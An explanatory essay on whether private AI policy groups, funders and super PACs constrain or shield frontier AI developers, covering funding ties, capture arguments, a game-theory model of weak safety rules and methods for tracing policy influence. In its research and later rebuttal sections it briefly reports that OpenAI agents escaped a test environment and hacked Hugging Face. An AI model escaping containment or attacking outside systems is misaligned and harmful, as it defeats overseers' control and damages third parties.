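# Do private AI policy organisations speed up or slow down frontier AI development?

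## The organisations and how they influence policy

Private AI policy organisations are bodies outside government that try to influence AI policy. They include think tanks, advocacy groups, charitable funders, trade associations and election committees. Since 2023, many of them have worked on the rules for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models. Some observers credit these organisations with rules that hold the companies back, while others think the organisations spare the companies from stricter rules.

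Governments have their own specialists, but the AI safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff, Alexander Berger, who runs the funder Coefficient Giving, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Berger wants philanthropy to build the expertise first, partly among people regulators might later hire.

### What the organisations want

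Grouping AI policy organisations by the policies they ask for is more useful than grouping them by legal form, because one network may own a charity, a lobbying arm and several election committees.

Some organisations want binding limits on frontier models. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human abilities. Encode AI helped shape California's AI legislation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is an important funder of groups on this side of the debate. In 2025 his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, according to *Follow the Power* in the partisan newsletter amuse. Humans First takes a similar message to conservatives. The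 Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 allies of President Trump signed the group's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. As the title suggests, the campaign has roots in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where evidence and reasoning suggest their money will do the most good.

The opposing groups want light federal rules. The largest is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US election committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes it as opposing regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It also wants one national law to override state laws, known as preemption. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben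 Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Build American AI is its affiliated nonprofit. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative ally, backs Republicans.

A third set of organisations cares mostly about harms that people already suffer, such as lost privacy or chatbots that hurt children. These include the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Common Sense Media and FairPlay. They have much less election money. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the field, found no election committee spending in 2026 by this group, which Gage calls the AI Ethics faction.

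Trade associations, such as TechNet, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, are funded by dues from member companies and lobby for positions their members can agree on. A developer can oppose a bill through its association without signing the opposition letter itself.

National security think tanks are harder to classify, because worry about China can lead both to controls on chip exports and to demands for faster building at home. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) between 2019 and 2021. That was almost all of its funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-founded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose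 Washington exhibition appears in Goldman's *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* (2025).

### Channels of influence

Most of these organisations use several of the following channels at once.

- Research. In August 2026 the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* recounts with some hostility.
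- Drafting bills. ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence and consulted on an American one. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, quotes TIME for this, after first claiming more and then correcting it.
- Placing staff in government. Georgetown went on paying Ben Buchanan, who had directed a CSET project, while he worked for the Biden administration, and the government reimbursed the university. The privately funded Horizon fellowships place people in Congress and agencies on a larger scale.
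- Testimony and public comments. Developers compete with outside groups here: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has testified to Congress in favour of limits on chip exports to China, as Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, notes.
- Public campaigns. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan after she co-wrote a draft law that paired federal safety rules with preemption, an episode that Leicht, in *The Flood*, regrets.
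- Voluntary standards. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and acting on dangerous results. Anthropic's February 2026 version recommends that major companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, which could give nonprofits such as METR a role that no statute created. A promise of this kind is a voluntary commitment: a company makes it in public, and no law obliges it to.
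- Election money. A Leading the Future committee spent millions against Alex Bores, author of New York's frontier AI law, in his losing run for Congress, as The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports. A committee from the rival Public First network, which has $40 million from Anthropic, backed him.

### Money from developers and their investors

Coefficient Giving is the funder that comes up most often. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the roughly $7 billion it has given away, chiefly through their foundation, Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. By September 2026 it was on course to direct $2 billion that year. These totals overstate its weight in AI policy because they also cover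 global health and farm animal welfare, but individual AI grants can still be large, such as the $36 million Redwood received in November 2025.

Coefficient has close links to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* calculates that this stake could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that they bring the couple no personal benefit. Berger replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient itself, and told Smith that it is "definitely not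 the Anthropic Foundation."

Much more money may come from developers' own staff. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. (Transformer has a stake in the subject because Coefficient is its primary funder.) According to Wilcox, Anthropic has since listed its shares at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the pledges would be worth about $150 billion, minus the effect of any dilution of the founders' stakes. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* reports that around half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a scheme under which the company matches their donations of shares. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying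 and political giving for a separate public benefit fund that it plans, but that restriction does not apply to what employees do with their own shares.

Before the listing, Berger used an outside estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI would together create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away around $40 billion annually. Nobody knows how much will go to AI policy. Leicht worries that only a handful of safety groups in Washington could absorb the policy money, so a few organisations with similar tactics would grow very large.

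The money also affects who checks the developers. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that money for independent scrutiny now rises and falls with the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. METR, which announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, says it refuses funding from AI developers, though it accepts free use of their models for testing. That rule blocks direct payment but does not settle how to treat a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares.

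*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner on September 17, 2026, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn of AI's possible harms. Critics regularly count the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism among these organisations. Tarbell pays for reporters in established newsrooms and has support from Moskovitz's philanthropy. Its director, Cillian Crosson, had answered a similar charge a year earlier in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. He said that the centre keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have full autonomy.

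The financial ties are real, but they are poor evidence of what a group will ask for. According to Ji, ControlAI's only publicly named funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet ControlAI wants to outlaw the technology that Anthropic says it is approaching. Even amuse, who considers the ties damning, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Funders may have more influence through the groups they choose not to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is hard to interpret, though, because funders turn down most applicants for ordinary reasons.

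### Groups that did not name OpenAI

A different problem arises when a group's partners don't know that a developer is paying for it. The San Francisco Standard reported such a case in the spring of 2026. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had been promoting rival California ballot measures on children and AI. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their efforts into one measure, which Common Sense had written, and OpenAI reportedly pledged $10 million to promote it. EPIC (2026) and other groups urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

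In March a new body, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policies that included age verification and limits on advertising to children. Many of its emails did not make clear that OpenAI was funding it, and its website did not mention the company. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. At least two groups withdrew when they learned of the company's involvement, and one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling". According to a French article, *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, coalition members and an OpenAI executive responded that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on children's safety with AI. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo.

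Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that OpenAI paid for the coalition, which sought endorsements from independent groups, although the headline suggests that OpenAI secretly paid for nonprofits' research. The funding was not legally secret. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it filed with California in January, gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the committee could have learned who was behind it, but the people who got the emails had little reason to look.

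Build American AI's funding is less clear, because US law does not require the group to disclose its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the group's director, Nathan Leamer, said in a text message in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He also said that Leading the Future funds the group. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had advised the super PAC when it was starting but had no current role. Leamer may have been counting the Brockmans' personal gift to the super PAC as OpenAI's money. In that case the denials could be accurate and his description could still seem natural to people inside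 the operation, but outsiders can't check this without a donor list.

### What it means to slow or accelerate AI

Arguments about these organisations often treat three different outcomes as one: stricter rules, safer conduct and slower growth in capability. Stricter rules mean more legal duties for developers or heavier penalties. Safer conduct includes testing a model more thoroughly, guarding it better or holding back a dangerous one. Slower growth in capability means that new models improve less quickly than they otherwise would have. Strictly speaking, only a change in the rate of capability growth slows or speeds up frontier development.

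Stricter rules, safer conduct, later releases and slower development can each happen without the others. New York's law requires developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches, but a company could comply fully without delaying the training of its next model. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics attribute that argument to his self-interest as an Anthropic employee, and they may be right, but some safety measures do fit his description. Release dates are also an unreliable measure of development speed. Leicht describes developers who respond to erratic federal controls by using their best models internally instead of releasing them. Public releases then slow down, but the company still has those models and can use them to build the next one.

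The companies' leaders are divided in the same way. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have called for "pacing" frontier development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia prefer safeguards that let development continue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of frontier developers went further than most lobbyists do and asked the government, in a letter that Encode helped to organise, to slow automated AI development itself. Judging whether such a request had any effect would require a measure of capability rather than a count of new laws. One such measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time.

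## The pressure argument and the shield argument

The pressure argument is that advocacy by AI policy organisations produces or preserves rules that constrain frontier developers, while the shield argument is that it protects those developers from stronger rules than the ones they get. People on both sides mostly agree about what the organisations do, but disagree about what would have happened without them.

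### How advocacy could constrain developers

The pressure argument has three steps.

1. Outside groups supply expertise that legislators lack and get the public to care about the subject.
2. Legislators respond with bills that they would not otherwise have written.
3. The bills become law and impose duties that companies resist.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, based its case on the second step. It argued that AI safety had plenty of researchers but too few people who turned research into legislative text and took it round congressional offices. Companies do not neglect that work. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures quoted by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

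Outside groups seem to supply expertise. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least through public comments alone.

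However, supplying evidence does not necessarily change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also excluded mass-comment campaigns from their sample, partly because earlier research found that such campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical knowledge in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The discussion was about industry-funded staff, but the same could be true of charity-funded fellows.

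Public concern about AI is easier to document than the effects of that concern. The free-market R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. R Street thinks that safety advocates stoke these fears, but a poll can't show where an opinion came from. Research on climate activism offers a rough comparison. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage, but only moderate evidence for effects closer to legislation, on voting and how politicians communicate.

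Groups may also pressure the wrong people. The advertisements against Lori Trahan, which Leicht regrets, penalised a legislator who was offering part of what safety groups wanted. Leicht's worry about a few large groups using similar tactics applies here too, because such groups would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

Companies have a strong counter-argument at the third step, that regulation will give China the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea of giving up oversight now to win the race, then making rules later from a position of strength. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI rules could hurt competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amodei, who now favours pacing, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American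 development would hand power to adversaries. Something similar may have happened in China, where the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI before issuing them.

Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that extra speed makes a country more secure. He rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, although much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation.

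If Abiri is right that good regulation slows AI development only slightly, every step in the pressure argument could happen without slowing development much. Some critics go further and say that warnings about powerful AI sped up the race to build it.

### Four ways advocacy could protect developers

Regulatory capture is an outcome in which regulated firms shape policy to serve themselves at the public's expense. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must be the reason. This excludes bad laws that no company influenced, lobbying that fails, and lobbying that produces a good law.

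Private AI policy organisations can be part of what Wei and colleagues call indirect capture, in which companies influence think tanks, academics or the media, who then influence policymakers. This doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The former congressional staffer pointed out that industry can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit it, "rather than paying them to change their view".

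The shield argument also holds only if, without the organisation, legislators would have had a realistic chance of passing a stronger policy. Critics make four versions of the argument, and they disagree about what the stronger or better policy would have been.

Some critics, including the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, think that voluntary schemes replace law. The institute wants governments to learn from the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and works, a much stronger requirement than a company's promise to test its own product.

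Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, could help a voluntary scheme displace a binding one. Developers present the tests as rigorous, which makes a safety framework that relies on them look trustworthy, but they also describe the science of testing as immature, which makes it seem too early to write the tests into law. The obvious remedy is more research, some of which the companies fund, and that research makes the tests look more rigorous. In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

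That was reasonable to say if the tests really were immature. Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect people and still help a company avoid or shape regulation. They also give examples from privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match people's online activity with their purchases in shops, and Google said that neither side could see the other's personally identifiable information. The encryption protected the data, but it also supported an argument that privacy law did not apply.

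A second group of critics accepts that laws may pass but expects weak laws to displace strong ones, because legislators who have acted once may feel less need to act again. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law, since it would have to change little and its competitors would have to match it. Holly Elmore makes a related complaint that Coefficient Giving won't fund PauseAI US. If funders support only moderate groups, legislators will mostly hear moderate demands. This argument fails if the stronger bill never had the votes, and critics seldom show that it did.

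Others say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Researchers who work on discrimination, surveillance and labour have often made this complaint. Yew and Judge similarly argue that a focus on the behaviour of advanced models hides the workers whom AI development depends on. AI Now shares the concern for people whom AI affects today, and in 2025 it joined other groups in publishing a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the White House's own plan. This version of the argument holds only if attention is scarce. A committee with only one AI hearing has to choose between bioweapons and wrongful arrests, but a legislature that passes several AI bills in a session may have room for both.

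The fourth version comes from opponents of regulation, who say that costly rules protect large firms from small rivals. This is the oldest theory of capture, and the economist George Stigler made it famous in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) gives three reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

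In this version, safety groups can be sincere and still serve the largest companies. The R Street Institute compares them to the Baptists in an old story about American alcohol laws, who supported bans on Sunday sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers supported the same bans because they sold illegal alcohol. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, was less charitable in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

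Groups other than large AI companies could also benefit from a captured regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry could use it to protect themselves from AI. A regulator captured in this way would work against AI developers.

This last version is a reason to regulate less, while the other three are reasons to regulate more or to regulate different things. A safety group that got governments to impose expensive duties on frontier developers would confirm Sacks's suspicions but address much of AI Now's criticism. Citing all these critics together, as if they agreed that safety groups serve industry, obscures that they want opposite policies.

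Those who allege capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate complaints about capture are sincere, citing statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. The firm's founders are now among the main donors to Leading the Future.

### Replies from the safety groups

Safety groups' best reply is to the claim about small rivals. Many of the rules they support apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, so most small companies never come under them. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The cost of training keeps small firms out with or without a law. The reply gets weaker if training becomes much cheaper or if legislators lower the threshold.

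In early 2024, another interviewee, an executive at a US think tank, said that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic is a listed company with a great deal to protect.

Safety groups can answer the charge about weak laws by saying that a modest law gives regulators information and gives legislators something to strengthen later. They can also argue that Leading the Future would have had little reason to spend millions against Alex Bores if his New York law shielded the industry. That spending is decent evidence that some investors and executives dislike the law, but Anthropic funded the side that supported Bores, and a law that constrains one developer can suit another.

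Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a trial run for law, because legislators can copy whatever works. Karnofsky, for example, has promoted "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. New York's requirement that developers publish information about their safety protocols gives some support to the trial-run view, since it turned something companies had begun to do voluntarily into a legal duty. Critics could reply that writing existing practice into law in this way produces a weak law.

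The complaint about distraction is weaker than it was in 2023, because some of the risks safety groups warned about are no longer hypothetical. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Critics can still argue that discrimination or surveillance deserves more attention, but loss of control over AI systems is now a present harm too.

### What interviews and news articles can show

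Most studies of capture in AI are about companies, so they provide more evidence about the pressures on policy than about the effect of outside organisations.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people from civil society, including think tanks and a charitable foundation. The team did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company that developed general-purpose models.

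The interviewer showed participants a table of ways that industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and lobbying) in 13, and influence over academia in 10. These counts reflect which channels experts considered important, but they don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The table may also have prompted experts to mention channels they would not have raised themselves.

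The answers about outcomes are more useful for comparing versions of the shield argument. Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them were the sceptics quoted above. This is some evidence against Sacks's version, at least for early 2024. But the sample included no start-up founders or employees, and founders would be more likely to raise the problem.

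Most interviewees also did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They might have struggled to agree on what counts as capture, because they named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. Someone who cares most about safety can see capture in a policy that someone who cares most about growth considers good government.

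Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of corporate capture, drawing on earlier research, news reports and ten months of weekly meetings between experts. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had already collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The most common justification for resisting rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

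The number of instances depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The number also depends on judgement. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list, which is normal for this kind of work, but another team might have settled on a different one.

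Birhane and colleagues also use a broad definition, which includes companies' disregard for existing copyright or privacy law. This may be serious misconduct, but it need not involve influence over new rules. They say their results do not establish a causal link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes.

Neither study compares a policy that industry influenced with a similar policy that it did not. A close match between a company's request and a final law would not show that the company influenced the law, because legislators might have had their own reasons. Yew and Judge note, for example, that Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act and that the final law included an exemption. Many others wanted one too. The pressure argument has the same weakness when a safety group takes credit for a bill it supported. To show influence more reliably, researchers would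 need dated drafts and a record of who asked for each change.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can also fail without any lobbying. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to identify when a weak safety rule would make a product less safe than no rule.

Their game has two players. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, adapts it and sells the finished product. The product's performance and safety both start at zero. First, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. Next, the developer decides how much performance and safety to build in. The specialist sees the result and can add more of each. The two players then share the revenue, which rises with performance and safety, and each pays for what it added. If either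 walks away, there is no product and both get nothing.

In the simplest example, revenue equals performance plus safety, and the players split it equally. The cost of adding an amount of safety is the square of that amount, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the developer builds in safety *d* and the finished product has safety *s*, then safety earns the players the following amounts:

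- developer: *s*/2 − *d*²
- specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each player adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because any further increase would cost the player more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4, below the product's current 0.5, and makes only the specialist responsible for meeting it. The developer can then add no safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. It does so because its earnings from safety rise from 0.1875 to 0.2. The specialist does only the minimum, so safety falls to 0.4.

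The table shows this case and three others. The payoffs include what each player earns from performance.

| Minimum safety level | Safety added by developer | Safety of finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.35 for developer only | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
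| 0.5 for developer, 1.0 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In this example, a rule that sets a minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety if that minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer does better by carrying on as before. Above it, the rule makes the product safer than it would be without regulation.

In the last row, stricter rules surprisingly leave both companies better off. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but neither can rely on the other to do it. Once the developer has invested, the specialist has no reason to add more than 0.25. Binding rules solve this by committing both companies to invest more. But if the required minimum is too high, one company withdraws and there is no product.

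Laufer and colleagues prove that these results extend beyond one set of numbers. If costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both players would invest in both performance and safety without regulation, some weak rule will backfire. Many of these games also have rules that benefit everyone, provided that spending on safety does not raise or lower the cost of performance too much. A rule can still backfire even if the companies can renegotiate their shares of the revenue after they learn it.

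This result partly supports the worry about weak laws. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models. In the game, that arrangement is the most likely to backfire. A weak rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in the game, so the result is not a reason to oppose a modest law on frontier developers. The game also leaves out the possibility that a weak law uses up the political will for a stronger one, because the regulator acts only once and nobody lobbies it.

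The simplest example also treats safety and speed as separate. Performance is 0.5 in all four rows of the table because adding safety does not make performance harder to achieve. In reality, safety and performance may compete for the same researchers and computing power, in which case a safety rule could slow development. The game allows for this trade-off but can't show how large it is.

The result also assumes that the developer expects the specialist to obey the rule, and that there is only one developer, so the developer need not worry that the specialist will switch to a safer competitor. Most importantly, it assumes that the specialist can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. A medical software company can add checks on the advice its product gives patients, but it can't prevent theft of the original model from the developer, and it may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge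 of biology that the developer left in.

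## How to test direction and assign credit

Whether a policy constrains frontier developers is a separate question from whether a particular organisation brought it about. A group can celebrate a strict law it had nothing to do with, or have great influence over a law that does very little.

### Which way policy moved

The answer depends on whether an AI law is compared with no law or, as in the shield argument, with a stronger law that might have passed. Almost any AI law adds duties compared with no law. Six kinds of evidence could help settle the question.

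| Evidence | If the pressure argument is right | If the shield argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between drafts | Duties survive or grow after outside groups get involved | Duties shrink after outside groups get involved |
| Existing practice | Developers must do things they were not doing before | The law describes what leading developers already do |
| Developers' spending | Developers pay to defeat or weaken the bill | Developers pay to support the bill, or leave it alone |
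| Stronger proposals | No stronger bill had a realistic chance | A stronger bill had a realistic chance and lost it to the weaker one |
| Enforcement | Regulators act and companies change their conduct | Regulators rarely act and little changes |
| Share prices on the day of news | Developers' shares fall relative to the market | Developers' shares rise relative to the market |

A researcher can use drafts as evidence by marking every duty that legislators added, cut or narrowed between versions, then comparing the dates of those changes with the dates of letters and meetings. But sponsors often weaken a bill to win votes, and some start by asking for more than they expect to get. Suppose a duty to hire outside auditors disappears just after a safety group endorses a milder version. The group may have shielded developers from the duty, or, if the sponsor was already three votes short, it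 may have saved the rest of the bill.

The fairest baseline for judging a law's effect is what companies did before anyone introduced the bill. Companies sometimes change their conduct because they see a law coming, which makes the law look redundant by the time it passes. It also helps to look at each developer separately, because a law modelled on one company's safety framework may demand much more of the others. Even for that company, the law may matter years later by preventing it from dropping a promise it no longer wants to keep.

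Spending is hard to interpret because a company should consider how much its money changes the odds of a law passing, as well as how much the law would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost a developer $100 million. A campaign that cuts the chance of passage by ten percentage points is worth up to $10 million to the company, but if the vote is almost certain and the campaign would cut the chance by only one point, it is worth up to $1 million. Low spending could therefore mean that the law would cost the company little or that the outcome is nearly settled. High spending could reflect fear of the next law. Federal disclosures don't show which explanation is right. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports that an organisation must disclose its total lobbying spending and the bills it lobbied on, but the total leaves out efforts to get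 citizens to contact Congress.

Evidence about stronger proposals bears most directly on the shield argument. A proposal was a realistic alternative if it had a committed sponsor, something close to enough votes, and a president or governor who might have signed it. If supporters of such a proposal then moved to a weaker bill that an outside group was promoting, there is a good case for the shield argument. Teles and Schmitt's *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, gives some support to both sides. It observes that modest laws often convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and exhaust the campaigners who wanted more. But it also describes how American states' welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s emboldened politicians to try more ambitious national changes. Researchers may need to wait several years to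 see which effect a modest AI law has.

A law without enforcement may amount to a voluntary commitment. A lack of court cases could mean that nobody enforces the law or that everyone complies with it, so it is more useful to check whether the regulator has staff, whether it has asked companies for documents, and whether companies changed anything after it asked. The size of penalties matters too. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year brings in $1 million in less than an hour, so a fine of that size could deter it only by harming its reputation.

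Researchers could in principle use share prices to estimate what investors think a law will cost a company. The usual method, an event study, estimates how the company's shares normally move with the market, then subtracts the change this predicts from the actual change on the day of the news. If the shares normally match the market, and the market rises 2% on the day a governor signs a bill while the shares rise 1%, the unexplained change is −1%.

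Share prices move only when news surprises investors, though. If a law would cut a company's value by 5% and investors already put the chance of passage at 80%, signing it should lower the price by only about 1%. A price can rise when a costly law passes if investors had feared a worse one, which would fit the shield argument. If costly rules protect large firms, as some opponents of regulation say, the largest developers' shares should rise while those of smaller rivals fall. But share prices measure what is good for shareholders, which is only loosely related to how strict a law is. The test is also hard to run because Anthropic listed its shares only in late 2026, and prices for Google and Meta mostly reflect their other businesses.

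### Why a company's position proves little

Company support for an AI bill is weak evidence about the bill, though people often rely on it, because a company could take either position on almost any bill. A developer might support a strict law because it thinks the law is right, because it already complies and its competitors don't, or because it expects legislators to pass something and wants to help write it. It might support an ineffective law for much the same reasons. Developers also sometimes oppose mild laws because they expect stricter ones to follow, or because loud opposition can help them bargain for amendments.

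The specific amendments a company requests in a letter show which duties it objects to. If a company supports a duty that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors, its support is probably sincere, though the law may still be weak. The letters of its trade associations are also worth checking.

### Tracing a change to one organisation

If the evidence shows that a law became stricter, several organisations will probably claim the credit. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, advises evaluators to start with a narrow claim. For example, a researcher can check whether an aide used a particular memo to write a particular section, whereas "the think tank influenced the bill" is too vague to refute.

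Process tracing tests a causal claim about one event against the evidence we would expect to find if the claim were true. For example, a think tank might claim that its memo put a duty to report safety incidents into a state bill. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four kinds of test, which differ in whether a claim must pass them to be true and whether passing is enough to establish it.

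- A straw in the wind makes the claim slightly more or less plausible. The think tank's director had lunch with the bill's sponsor a month before the duty appeared, but sponsors have lunch with many people.
- A hoop test is one that the claim must pass to survive. The memo must have reached the sponsor's office before the duty appeared in a draft. If it arrived a week later, the claim is false. If it arrived in time, it may still have gone unread.
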